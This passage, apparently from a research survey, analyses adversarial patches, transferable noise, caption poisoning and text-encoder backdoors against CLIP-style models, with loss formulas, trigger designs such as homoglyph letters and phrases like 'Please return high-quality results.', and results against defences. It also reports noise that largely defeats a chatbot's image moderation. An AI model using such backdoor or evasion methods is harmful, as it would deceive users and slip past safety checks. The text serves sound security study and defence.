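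In most retrieval tests, the patch reduced performance less for text queries than for image queries. The most extreme case was ResNet-101 on NUS-WIDE with a patch trained on Wikipedia, where performance dropped by 33.8 points for image queries and 0.6 for text queries. A patch that shifts all images in roughly the same direction would have this effect, so the neighbour loss may not always prevent such a shift.

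### Noise, pruning and adversarial training

Zhou and colleagues tested three defences, including random noise and pruning. Adding noise to the input images considerably lowered retrieval accuracy on clean images but weakened the attack only slightly. Pruning, which removes some of the encoder's parameters, also could not stop the attack without harming normal accuracy.

The third defence was adversarial training, in which the victim adds noise to the training images for the downstream model. Across four encoders and four datasets, the patch lowered retrieval scores by 46.8 points on average after this training and by 45.4 without it. The defence probably fails because only the layers on top of CLIP learn from the noisy images, so the encoder still turns a patched image into a misleading embedding, and training on noise doesn't prepare those layers for a patch.

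None of these defences is designed to find the patch itself. CLIPGuard covers the most sensitive region of each image, which seems better suited to an attack that depends on one small area.

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, use nearly the same neighbour formula for defence. They fine-tune two encoders on adversarial images so that the relations between the images' embeddings stay close to those between the embeddings of clean images. A third encoder learns only from clean local data, and the system gives more weight to the encoders that are more confident about an image. The defender does the adversarial tuning once and can reuse the encoders for several tasks. Lei and colleagues tested the defence on encoders trained on images alone and against faint noise, so how well it would work against AdvCLIP's patch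 on CLIP is unknown.

### The patch on encoders it was not made for

AdvCLIP assumes that the attacker and the victim use the same encoder. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, measured how well it works when the encoders differ, using retrieval on Flickr30K. They counted an attack on a query as successful if the top result became wrong. AdvCLIP succeeded 76% to 83% of the time on the encoder it was optimised for, but only 6% to 28% on other versions of CLIP.

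Later attacks transfer to other models better than AdvCLIP does. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) presents ETU, faint noise designed to work on models the attacker has never seen. In the 2026 tests, ETU noise made with ViT-B/16 succeeded 21% to 61% of the time on the other four CLIP encoders, compared with 12% to 28% for AdvCLIP. The 2026 paper's own method, HRA, succeeded 55% to 89% of the time when it also replaced a word in each text, and 28% to 76% with the image noise alone.

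HRA's noise changes direction less erratically during training because each step uses the previous gradient and an estimate of the next few. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this keeps the noise from depending on quirks of a single encoder. Ye, Li and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, instead attribute poor transfer to objectives that treat images and texts alike and neglect the relations between embeddings. But AdvCLIP's neighbour loss uses these relations, and its patch still transfers poorly.

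### X-Transfer: one pattern from many encoders

The largest improvement came from using more encoders to compute the pattern. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, optimise one noise pattern $\delta$ against a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders. At each step they choose $k$ of them and minimise

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),f_i(x)\big)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{12}{255}.$$

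This loss only pushes each noisy image away from its clean original. It uses no captions, neighbour graph or generator.

The selection rule favours encoders that the noise does not yet fool, as well as those it has rarely selected. With a pool of 16, choosing one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8. The rule was only slightly better than choosing encoders at random from the same pool, with an average ASR of 69.2% compared with 66.9%.

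Huang and colleagues define ASR in a third way, as the share of the original performance that the attack removes. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% is an ASR of 60 points in the AdvCLIP paper but 75% by this definition. The next table gives the average ASR for zero-shot classification on eight datasets and nine CLIP encoders outside X-Transfer's pool. It includes C-PGC, an attack from *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024).

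| Attack | Encoders used to compute it | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 1 | 3.1% |
| ETU | 1 | 49.8% |
| C-PGC | 1 | 51.6% |
| X-Transfer's loss with one encoder | 1 | 48.4% |
| X-Transfer | 16 | 69.2% |
| X-Transfer | 64 | 75.6% |

The 3.1% probably understates AdvCLIP's strength. The nine test encoders include OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which Huang and colleagues list as the source of this AdvCLIP pattern. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a classifier built on that encoder misclassified 99.73% of patched ImageNet photos. A similar result here would alone have raised the ImageNet average to about 11%, but the average was 2.5%. Either the average leaves out that encoder or AdvCLIP worked much less well in this test. The Flickr30K results are a better guide to how AdvCLIP transfers, and it is well behind later attacks there too.

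X-Transfer's results also weaken the case for the neighbour graph. With one encoder, its distance loss did about as well as ETU and C-PGC, which use losses designed for models like CLIP. When Huang and colleagues used ETU's loss in X-Transfer with 16 encoders, the ASR was 48.2%, compared with 69.2% for the plain distance loss. Pushing images away from their originals can therefore be enough for a strong universal attack. The neighbour loss may still help a small patch computed from one encoder, the setting Zhou and colleagues tested.

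Huang and colleagues also made a patch version, which reached an ASR of 49.9% with 16 encoders, 55.9% with 32 and 96.0% with 64. Training sets the patch's shape and area, with a penalty for covering more of the image, and that penalty was only a third as strong with 64 encoders as with 16. The patch may therefore have been larger with 64 encoders, which would explain part of the jump. Without knowing its size, we can't compare the 96.0% directly with results for a patch limited to 3% of the image.

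The patch also defeated encoders that had themselves undergone adversarial training, a stronger defence than training only the layers on top. On two such encoders, FARE and TeCoA, the patch reached an average ASR of 96.2% and 95.8%, while X-Transfer's noise reached only 13.4% and 6.6%. Training these encoders to resist very faint noise did not protect them from large changes in one area.

Many chatbots that accept images process them with a CLIP encoder, so the noise also affects these systems. X-Transfer's noise lowered caption scores on MSCOCO by 29.6% for LLaVA-7B and 64.1% for BLIP2, while AdvCLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA-7B's score and lowered BLIP2's by 5.5%.

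### Choosing the wrong answer, and patches on real objects

AdvCLIP does not let the attacker choose the wrong answer, but a version of X-Transfer does. Its noise moves images towards a text the attacker picks, such as a description of a shark flying over a bridge. Huang and colleagues added this text to the list of classes and counted how often the model chose it. Across ten texts and the nine unseen encoders, the average was 80.4%, and on ImageNet it was 57.2%. The result resembles a targeted backdoor, although the attacker has not changed the model.

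*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (May 2026) discusses attacks that use a pre-trained encoder to mislead any system built on it, and reports no earlier attack of this kind that aimed for a chosen answer. X-Transfer is at least a partial exception, since it had steered zero-shot classification towards chosen texts a year earlier.

Zhou and colleagues prefer patches to noise partly because a patch is easier to use in the physical world, but in their experiments they paste the patch onto digital images. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, designed a patch for infrared cameras that a person can wear as a cold pad under a jacket. They made it from thick curved lines because fine detail would disappear in an infrared image. Their loss resembles AdvCLIP's in that it moves images of people away from the usual embeddings of people and changes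 which images are neighbours. They search for the lines by trial and error, using the embeddings the model returns but not its weights.

In digital tests, the patch made OpenAI's ViT-L/14, adapted to infrared images, misclassify 94.33% of people, compared with at most 22.67% for three earlier infrared patterns. The rates for three other CLIP-type encoders were 61.67%, 48.00% and 34.33%. Each side of the square patch is a quarter of the person's height, so it is easier to notice in the infrared image than a small patch in the corner of a photo. Hu and colleagues also filmed people wearing it at distances of about 6 to 13 metres and found that it could still mislead the models, though less reliably under some real conditions.

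## Ye et al.'s perturbations, trained on CLIP to fool other models

AdvCLIP's patch worked poorly on versions of CLIP other than the one it was computed for. In 2023, Ye and colleagues tried a more ambitious transfer, using CLIP mainly as a surrogate model to compute noise that fools ordinary image classifiers. These classifiers have their own architectures and training data, and no text encoder.

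An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's classifier can train the noise on a surrogate model they can inspect and hope that it also fools the victim's. This often works because networks trained on photos learn some of the same features, but the noise can also exploit quirks of the surrogate that other networks don't share. Ye and colleagues chose CLIP as the surrogate because it had learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, and because its text encoder lets an attacker measure how the noise changes an image's meaning. Huang and colleagues later gave a related reason, that CLIP encoders already work across many kinds of images and tasks without retraining.

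### Noise computed separately for each image

The attacker trains a generator $G$, a neural network that takes an image $x$ and outputs an altered version of it. A limit then keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value:

$$x'=\min\big(x+\epsilon,\ \max(G(x),\,x-\epsilon)\big).$$

Ye and colleagues set the limit $\epsilon$ to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, or two and a half times the limit in Bai BadCLIP.

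Ye et al. call the result a universal perturbation, which is misleading because only the generator is universal. It takes the image as input, so the noise can differ from one image to the next, whereas AdvCLIP's patch is the same on every image. The attacker therefore has to run the generator on each image, which is quick, and cannot compute one pattern and reuse it.

The generator learns from labelled images while CLIP's weights stay fixed. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the embeddings of the clean and the altered image, and $v_c$ the embedding of the text for class $c$, all scaled to length 1. Let $y$ be the correct class and $z$ the class whose text is least similar to the clean image. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

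$$L_{\text{feat}}=-\|u-u'\|^2,$$

$$L_{\text{tri}}=\|u'-v_z\|^2+\max\big(0,\ \alpha-\|u'-v_y\|^2\big),$$

$$L_{\text{cls}}=\frac{1}{0.1+H}.$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives the correct class for the altered image.

$L_{\text{feat}}$ moves the image's embedding away from its clean original. $L_{\text{tri}}$ moves the embedding towards the least similar text and away from the correct one, until the squared distance to the correct text reaches the margin $\alpha$. For a photo of a dog, the least similar text might be the one for "container ship". $L_{\text{cls}}$ falls as CLIP becomes less sure of the correct class. It is 10 when CLIP is certain of "dog" and about 0.2 when the probability of "dog" is 1%, so it adds little to the loss once CLIP gets the image wrong.

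Ye and colleagues call this a semantic perturbation. They steer the embedding towards another class because noise that only pushed it away from "dog" might leave it in a region with no clear meaning. They expect this to make the attack more effective. The attacker still doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives, since $z$ depends on the image.

### Rewriting the prompt to make the task harder

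With the image losses alone, the generator only has to fool CLIP with one wording of the class texts, such as "A clean photo of a dog". Ye and colleagues therefore alternate between training the generator and rewriting the prompt, except for the class name, so that CLIP recognises the altered images again.

To find the words worth changing, they mask each one in turn. Let $T$ be the current wording, $T_{-n}$ the same wording with word $n$ masked, and $y'$ the wrong class that CLIP chose. The word's score is

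$$S_n=\max\big(0,\ p(y'\mid x',T)-p(y'\mid x',T_{-n})\big).$$

A high score means the word was helping the attack, because CLIP becomes less confident in the wrong class without it. The method uses the language model GPT-2 to generate replacements for the high-scoring words and keeps the ones that most increase the probability of the correct class. The aim is to restore the correct class for most of the altered images.

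The generator then trains against the new prompt. Ten rounds take about eight hours on one consumer graphics card. The paper calls the text step a defence, but it only makes CLIP harder for the generator to fool during training. It doesn't protect anyone's system, and a victim such as a ResNet-50 classifier has no prompt to rewrite. Noise that fools CLIP under many wordings presumably has to disrupt more of the image's content than noise that fools it under one.

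Training curves on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The attack on ResNet-50 improved steadily with the alternation, but without it the attack improved at first and then weakened, which suggests that the generator was overfitting to CLIP.

### How much the alternation adds

Ye and colleagues compared several versions of the attack on CLIP and on a ResNet-50 classifier they had not used to train the noise. The table shows accuracy on validation images, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

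| Version | CLIP, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.0% | 76.5% | 94.6% |
| Image attack without alternation | 9.7% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Random new prompt in each round | 9.1% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Full method | 7.8% | 25.3% | 41.8% |
| Noise trained on ResNet-50 itself | 41.9% | 6.0% | 13.4% |

The alternation makes little difference against CLIP, whose accuracy is below 10% with or without it, but it helps the perturbations fool other models. On ImageNet, it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by a further 29 points.

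Random prompts did not improve transfer on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they produced about half of the 29-point gain, so some of the benefit there comes simply from varying the text. Ye and colleagues conclude that random prompts do little for transfer and credit the careful rewriting instead, which fits the CIFAR-10 results but not the ImageNet ones.

The version without alternation is also a weak baseline on ImageNet. UAN, an older generator-based attack, cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.3% when Ye and colleagues trained it on CLIP without prompt rewriting. The full method beats UAN by 12 points on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10. Both are clear improvements, but the ImageNet gain is less than half the gain over the version without alternation.

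There is little evidence that steering images towards a different meaning helps. Removing $L_{\text{tri}}$ from the image attack raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.4 points on ImageNet and lowered it by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, meaning the attack transferred slightly better to CIFAR-10 without it. Removing either of the other two losses also made only a small difference. These tests appear to leave out the alternation, so the losses may matter more in the full method.

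### Transfer to other architectures

The next table gives ImageNet accuracy for seven classifiers that neither method used as its surrogate.

| Classifier | No attack | UAN trained on ResNet-50 | Ye's method, trained on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.3% | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.6% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| VGG-11 | 69.2% | 16.4% | 15.6% |
| VGG-19 | 72.5% | 15.6% | 19.9% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 69.8% | 32.4% | 23.4% |
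| MobileNetV2 | 72.1% | 11.3% | 25.7% |
| SimpleViT | 80.9% | 60.5% | 44.8% |

The noise clearly transfers, since every classifier lost at least 36 points. It is harder to tell whether CLIP is a better surrogate than an ordinary classifier. Ye and colleagues report an average accuracy across five families of networks of 23.3% under their method and 31.0% under UAN trained on ResNet-50. But these averages include CLIP and ResNet-50, and each attack is strongest on the model it was trained on.

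Leaving out both surrogates and averaging the remaining four families in the same way gives 26.8% for Ye's method and 29.4% for UAN. UAN is slightly stronger on three of these families: the ResNets, the VGG networks and the two small mobile networks. Ye's method leads overall only because of the fourth, SimpleViT, a Vision Transformer. The surrogate CLIP model, ViT-B/32, is also a Vision Transformer, and Ye and colleagues observe that attacks transfer better between similar architectures. The advantage may therefore come from the type of network rather than from CLIP's training on images and text. Repeating the test with a ResNet version of CLIP would help to separate these two explanations.

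On CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell from 89.9% to 30.5%, while UAN trained on ResNet-50 reduced it to 41.4%. Accuracy on the altered images varied widely between classifiers, with 64.5% for VGG-11 and 20.0% for MobileNetV2.

### Transfer from other kinds of images

An attacker may also lack images like the victim's. To test this case, Ye and colleagues added their method to three older attacks, GAP, CDA and LTAP, and trained the generators on comics, paintings or chest X-rays. They then attacked 5,000 ImageNet photos and reported attack success rates, so higher numbers here mean a stronger attack.

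Adding the method raised the average success rate in all nine combinations, by 2.9 to 13.2 percentage points. The largest gain was for GAP trained on chest X-rays, from 22.8% to 36.0%. The highest average was 54.3%, for LTAP trained on paintings, up from 51.1% without the method.

Most of the improvement was on CLIP and SimpleViT. On ResNet-152, the gain was at most 6.6 points and usually below 1.5. (The paper prints one gain as 10.8 points, but the rates beside it, 38.8% and 39.6%, differ by 0.8.) CLIP is one of the three models in the average, so part of the reported gain again comes from attacking the surrogate.

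In a final test, the generator was trained on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, and used to attack three ImageNet classifiers. GAMA, an earlier attack, cut their average accuracy from 58.6% to 21.2%. Adding Ye et al.'s method lowered it to 19.9%, though it made the attack on one of the classifiers slightly weaker.

### CLIP as a surrogate after Ye et al.

Two other attacks use CLIP's text encoder to guide a generator but train the noise against a separate classifier. In *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), that classifier is VGG-16, and the tests include fine-grained classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) feeds the generator CLIP's embedding of a text about the target class, so the attacker can choose which wrong class the model predicts.

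In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP encoders to compute noise that, when added to an image, is meant to make a model describe a different image chosen by the attacker. They tested the noise on ten commercial models, which they had not queried when computing it. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. An attempt counted as a success if a language model rated the description of the altered image as similar enough to the description of the chosen one.

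This method, O-Attack, optimises the noise separately for each image instead of training a generator. It compares images and captions in several of CLIP's later layers as well as in the final output. It also randomly switches off parts of the encoders so that the noise cannot depend on their exact details, a purpose similar to that of Ye's changing prompts. When Nie and colleagues removed the captions from the objective, the success rate on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 64.2%.

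The noise limit was 16 on the 0–255 scale, higher than Ye's. With a limit of 8, the success rate on those six models was 47.7%. AnyAttack, which trains a generator as Ye's method does, succeeded only 2.1% of the time on the ten models. But the test required models to give a particular wrong description, which is much harder than causing any error, so it doesn't show how Ye's noise would perform.

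O-Attack also got past image moderation. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and in one comparison the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning.

Noise made for CLIP still works less well on some other encoders. In a preliminary test in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a paper about attacks on AI agents, the success rate was 82% on a CLIP encoder but 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper gives these figures as rounded and indicative only.

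### Why this is not a backdoor

Yao and colleagues class Ye's work as a backdoor attack and say that, like work by Liang's group, it uses proxy datasets to optimise image triggers. The description of proxy datasets is fair, since Ye's generator can learn from comics or X-rays before attacking photos. They probably call it a backdoor attack because they sort attacks by whether they work through images or text, the distinction that matters most for their paper on text attacks.

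The attack also looks a little like Bai BadCLIP, since both combine faint image noise with changes to a prompt. But Ye's attacker uses the rewritten prompts only during training, and the victim never receives them.

Ye et al.'s attack is not a backdoor, because it has no fixed trigger or target class and its noise works on classifiers that nobody has tampered with. Ye and colleagues describe BadEncoder as injecting backdoors, but they don't describe their own attack that way.

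CleanCLIP and the filters for poisoned pairs don't suit this attack, because they are designed to remove an association that an attacker planted, and Ye et al.'s perturbations don't rely on one. A defender would instead need a classifier that resists the noise, or a way to detect or clean altered images before classifying them.

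## Text triggers and poisoned captions

Most of the attacks covered so far depend on something in the image, such as a patch or faint noise. A smaller group works through text, and researchers use "text attack" to mean three different things.

An attacker can attach false captions to unaltered images, so that a search for sheep returns pictures of aeroplanes. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this attack, known as mmPoison. An attacker can also put a trigger phrase in some training captions, so that any search containing the phrase returns pictures the attacker chose, as in ToxicTextCLIP (Yao and colleagues). A third method is to alter the text encoder's weights directly. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) does this to the text encoder of an image generator, and BadTextTower (Xiang and colleagues,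 2026) does it to CLIP's own.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who has to type the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| mmPoison | A way to add image-caption pairs to the training data | Nobody, since any search about the chosen subject is affected |
| ToxicTextCLIP, one chosen image | The same | Nobody, since the model mislabels the image itself |
| ToxicTextCLIP, trigger phrase | The same | The person searching, or software that edits their query |
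| *Rickrolling the Artist* | A copy of the text encoder, ordinary text, and a victim who downloads the altered encoder | The person requesting an image, perhaps unknowingly |
| BadTextTower | A copy of CLIP, labelled images, and a victim who downloads the altered model | The person searching, or software that edits their query |

### mmPoison: false captions and ordinary searches

An attacker can redirect searches for sheep by pairing captions about sheep with photos of aeroplanes in the training data. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's architecture or how the victim trains it. After training, searches for sheep bring up aeroplanes, even when the query was not among the poisoned captions. This is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, because the attack has no trigger.

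Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/32 for ten epochs on each of two sets of captioned photos, Flickr-PASCAL and COCO. On Flickr-PASCAL, they redirected sheep queries to aeroplanes with 125 false pairs (0.08% of the data). An aeroplane then appeared in the top ten results for 93.6% of sheep queries, compared with 20.0% for a baseline of randomly chosen queries. On COCO, they redirected boat queries to dogs with 1,420 false pairs (0.24%). A dog appeared in the top ten for 51.6% of boat queries, compared with 11.6% for the baseline.

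The result on COCO is weaker partly because the test is harder. Only 50 of its 3,900 test images were labelled as dogs, while 25 of the 500 in Flickr-PASCAL showed aeroplanes. Boat queries on COCO often returned a dog among the results, but a dog came first in only 1.2% of them. Aeroplanes came first in 28.0% of sheep queries on Flickr-PASCAL.

The attack can work even when the poisoned data comes from a different collection than the one people search. When Yang and colleagues put the false pairs in Visual Genome, another captioned set, and then searched Flickr-PASCAL, a photo of an aeroplane appeared in the top ten results for 96.0% of sheep queries. The attack also worked for most pairs of classes in PASCAL, but redirecting queries to photos of people was harder. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because many photos with other labels also show people, which weakens the effect of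 the poisoned pairs.

### Which encoder learns the false link

Training can fit a false pair by moving the sheep captions towards aeroplane photos or the aeroplane photos towards the sheep captions. Carlini and Terzis needed the image encoder to change because their trigger was in the image, but mmPoison works if either the text encoder or the image encoder changes.

Yang and colleagues tested this by freezing one encoder at a time. The table gives averages over five runs on Flickr-PASCAL, and its last column is the position of the highest-ranked aeroplane.

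| Encoders that training could change | Aeroplane first | Aeroplane in top five | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.8% | 86.1% | 2.4 |
| Image encoder only | 13.0% | 83.4% | 2.8 |
| Text encoder only | 25.1% | 75.4% | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0% | 0.3% | 83.6 |

Changing only the text encoder ranked an aeroplane first more often, while changing only the image encoder gave aeroplanes a better average rank. These differences are small compared with the gap between either version and the unchanged model, so freezing one encoder would not protect a developer who fine-tunes the other on poisoned data.

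The paper is less consistent about which encoder the poison changes more. Yang and colleagues conclude in the main text that image embeddings move further, but in five repeated runs on Flickr-PASCAL, text embeddings moved an average cosine distance of 0.103 and image embeddings 0.094. When they kept only one caption per image, image embeddings moved 0.047 and text embeddings 0.044. The results show that both encoders are vulnerable, but not that either is clearly more vulnerable.

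### Why false captions are easy to correct

Yang and colleagues tried two simple defences, and both worked. The first uses a separate copy of CLIP to measure the cosine distance between each image and its caption, and discards pairs above 0.80 before fine-tuning. Clean pairs clustered around 0.75 and false ones around 0.85. After filtering, an aeroplane reached the top ten for only 1.6% of sheep queries.

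The other defence fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs from Visual Genome. After 50 training steps, the share of sheep queries with an aeroplane in the top ten results fell from 93.6% to 3.2%.

Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no effect on the patch backdoor in the *CleanCLIP* paper. The difference is probably that Visual Genome includes sheep photos with sheep captions, which contradict the false pairs, whereas nothing in clean data contradicts a patch. An attacker who wants a text attack to survive fine-tuning therefore has a reason to use a phrase that clean captions don't contain.

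### ToxicTextCLIP: captions with a fitting background

ToxicTextCLIP is meant to make each false caption more effective. A caption usually describes more than its main subject. For example, one of Yao and colleagues' zebra captions also mentions people watching from a tent. If an attacker pairs that caption with a photo of a dog, training pulls the photo's embedding partly towards people and tents. A caption about zebras on grassland pulls it more directly towards "zebra".

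The method first separates each caption's background from its subject. It removes different combinations of words from the caption and scores what is left. Let $S$ be a shortened caption, $x$ the caption's original photo and $Z$ the average text embedding of the target class. With $f$ and $g$ as the image and text encoders, the score is

$$\cos\big(g(S),f(x)\big)-\cos\big(g(S),Z\big).$$

A high score means that the remaining words still describe the photo but have little to do with the class. In an invented example, "zebras grazing on dry grassland" would become "grazing on dry grassland". ToxicTextCLIP treats the highest-scoring version as the background, then ranks the full captions by how similar their backgrounds are to $Z$, so grassland would rank above a tent in this example.

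In a corpus of a million captions, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than the 30 captions that even a small attack would need, so ToxicTextCLIP generates more. A text generator takes the embedding of a selected caption, mixed with some of the photo's embedding, and turns it into new captions. The method keeps the new captions that overlap least in wording, adds them to the pool and repeats the selection.

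The attacker needs no access to the victim's model because this work uses a different one, OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The new captions also read more smoothly than the web captions they came from. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was 409, compared with 755 for the originals.

### Poisoning one image

Yao and colleagues trained CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder for ten epochs on one million pairs from CC3M. To test poisoning without a trigger, they chose 24 photos, assigned each a random wrong class and gave each 35 false captions. The model put 23 of the photos (95.83%) in their assigned classes, compared with 15 (62.50%) when the captions came from mmPoison. On a million pairs from YFCC, a noisier dataset, the numbers were 22 and 16.

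With only 24 photos the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap of eight photos on CC3M is large. The test is too small to show which part of the method matters more. Without selection the attack worked on 21 photos, and without generation on 20, according to the paper's table. (The paper's text gives these two results the other way round.)

### A phrase that returns boats

Carlini and Terzis put one patch on many different photos, whereas ToxicTextCLIP's backdoor puts the trigger in the captions. Yao and colleagues add the same phrase to captions about many different subjects and pair them all with photos of boats. As with the patch, nothing in the clean data counteracts the link, so the model learns to associate the phrase with boats.

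Yao and colleagues tested two triggers. They added the rare word "zx" to five captions for each of 20 boat photos, and they used 50 boat photos for the sentence "Please return high-quality results." When a query contained the sentence, the top result was a boat 98.68% of the time, compared with 0.38% for a model without the attack.

For comparison, a simple baseline adds the same triggers to randomly chosen captions. The table also covers three defences. It gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the single photos and Hit@1 for the triggers, with boats as the target. All results are for CC3M.

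| Defence | One photo: mmPoison | One photo: ToxicTextCLIP | "zx": baseline | "zx": ToxicTextCLIP | Sentence: baseline | Sentence: ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.50% | 95.83% | 72.13% | 92.66% | 64.41% | 98.68% |
| RoCLIP | 33.33% | 70.83% | 37.85% | 48.21% | 57.82% | 91.15% |
| CleanCLIP | 45.83% | 75.00% | 66.65% | 90.66% | 56.29% | 86.63% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.00% | 64.17% | 13.63% | 29.72% | 20.17% | 60.96% |

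Even the baseline is a serious attack, since without a defence it put a boat in the top ten for more than 96% of queries with either trigger. Careful captions mainly move the boat from near the top to first place. Selection seems to matter more than generation here. Without selection, Hit@1 fell to 78.91% for the sentence and, for "zx", to 65.26%, below the baseline. Without generation, the figures were 91.34% and 81.32%.

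CleanCLIP had little effect on the "zx" trigger. RoCLIP weakened "zx" far more than it weakened the sentence trigger. This may be because RoCLIP randomly alters words in captions during training, and changing one word can destroy "zx" but leaves most of a sentence intact.

Yao and colleagues say the attack bypasses all three defences, which overstates the results for SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP cut Hit@1 for the "zx" trigger by more than two-thirds, although the sentence trigger still worked in most queries. SafeCLIP may also have been at a disadvantage, since its standard warm-up takes six epochs and these runs lasted only ten. The results under defence don't include clean accuracy, so the effect of each defence on it is unknown. The reported figure of 64.17% must be an average over several runs or an error, because no whole number of successes out of 24 photos gives that percentage.

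ONION, a text-only defence, detected only about 3.2% of the poisoned captions with the sentence trigger. It looks for individual words that make a text less natural, and every word in that sentence is ordinary. The rare word "zx" should be easier to detect, but Yao and colleagues report a result only for the sentence. They also don't report testing the filter that stopped mmPoison. That filter might work here too, because a boat photo with a caption about a cat is still a mismatched pair.

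The sentence is a more realistic trigger than "zx" because a person might type it or an application might add it to every query, whereas hardly anyone would type "zx" by accident. An attacker who types "zx" into their own search affects only their own results. To harm others, they need software that inserts it or a text that other people copy. The trigger also has to work in the victim's system, and ToxicTextCLIP did not reliably steer text searches when Xiang and colleagues reproduced it.

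Yao and colleagues' method for choosing captions can also strengthen image triggers. Using those captions in Carlini and Terzis's patch attack raised Hit@1 from 79.27% to 85.73%.

### Backdoored text encoders in image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a text encoder to turn a text prompt into embeddings that guide the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder. In 2022, Struppek and colleagues retrained only this encoder. In their scenario, an attacker publishes the altered encoder online, for example under a web address that resembles the official one.

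The attack's main trigger is a letter that looks normal. The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "o" are nearly identical on a screen, but computers store them as different characters, so the encoder can respond to one and not the other. Emojis, acronyms and ordinary words also work as triggers. A backdoor can replace the whole request, so that a prompt for boats on a lake produces a portrait of the singer Rick Astley. It can also add an attribute, such as making the picture black and white.

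Let $g$ be the clean text encoder and $g'$ the altered one, which starts as a copy. Let $y$ be the text the attacker wants the generator to follow, and $w\oplus b$ the prompt $w$ with the trigger $b$ in it. For a backdoor that replaces the whole request, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}\cos\big(g(w),g'(w)\big)\;-\;\frac{0.1}{|X|}\sum_{w\in X}\cos\big(g(y),g'(w\oplus b)\big),$$

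where $X$ and $X'$ are batches of ordinary text. The first part keeps clean prompts where they were, and the second moves prompts with the trigger to the embedding of the attacker's text.

This objective is close to BadEncoder's, with text in place of images. Struppek and colleagues take the target embedding from the clean encoder, which stays fixed, so they don't need the third term that BadEncoder uses to keep its reference image's embedding from drifting as the encoder changes. They also need no images or labels, and planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card.

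One encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character, and the generated pictures still matched the attacker's texts. The altered encoder's zero-shot accuracy was only slightly below the clean model's 69.82%. Struppek and colleagues reported no ASR that could be compared with other attacks, because they considered success in image generation too hard to express as a single rate. They relied on similarity scores and example pictures instead. Some pictures kept traces of the original request until the researchers replaced more than one letter.

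The person requesting an image might never notice the trigger. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a tool that improves people's prompts and have it swap in the Cyrillic letter, or could post prompts online for others to copy. Neither is necessary if the trigger is an ordinary word, because people will type it themselves. In one demonstration, using the word "male" in a prompt gave the people in the pictures attributes chosen by the attacker. However, a trigger this common also gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong.

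A scan for non-Latin characters would catch the Cyrillic letter but not an emoji or an ordinary word. Struppek and colleagues also used the same technique for protection, linking words associated with nudity to an empty text so that the generator ignored them. Other prompts could still imply nudity without those words.

ToxicTextCLIP may also affect image generators through poisoned captions. Yao and colleagues asked CLIPDraw, which draws pictures under CLIP's guidance, for a photo of a cat, and added their trigger sentence to the end of the prompt. CLIP gave the picture from the backdoored model a 100% probability of being a boat, compared with 13.59% for the picture from the clean model. The test used a single prompt, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs.

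Unlike the generator in these tests, the newer Stable Diffusion 3 has several text encoders. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) reports that earlier work on text-encoder backdoors mainly used older models with one encoder, and it studies how attacks perform when the attacker changes different encoders. It also describes TWIST, a 2025 attack that directly edits selected weights of the text encoder, mostly to replace one object with another. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (2026) examines whether planting a backdoor also distorts the encoder's wider representation of meaning, which the trigger's success rate would not show.

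### BadTextTower: a query about cars that finds aeroplanes

BadTextTower applies a similar idea to systems that use CLIP to search, rank or choose images. The attacker supplies the whole CLIP model but changes only its text encoder. In Xiang and colleagues' main test, the trigger is the string "xbtd", placed in front of a text about cars, and the target is aeroplanes. They trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs.

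The objective has three parts:

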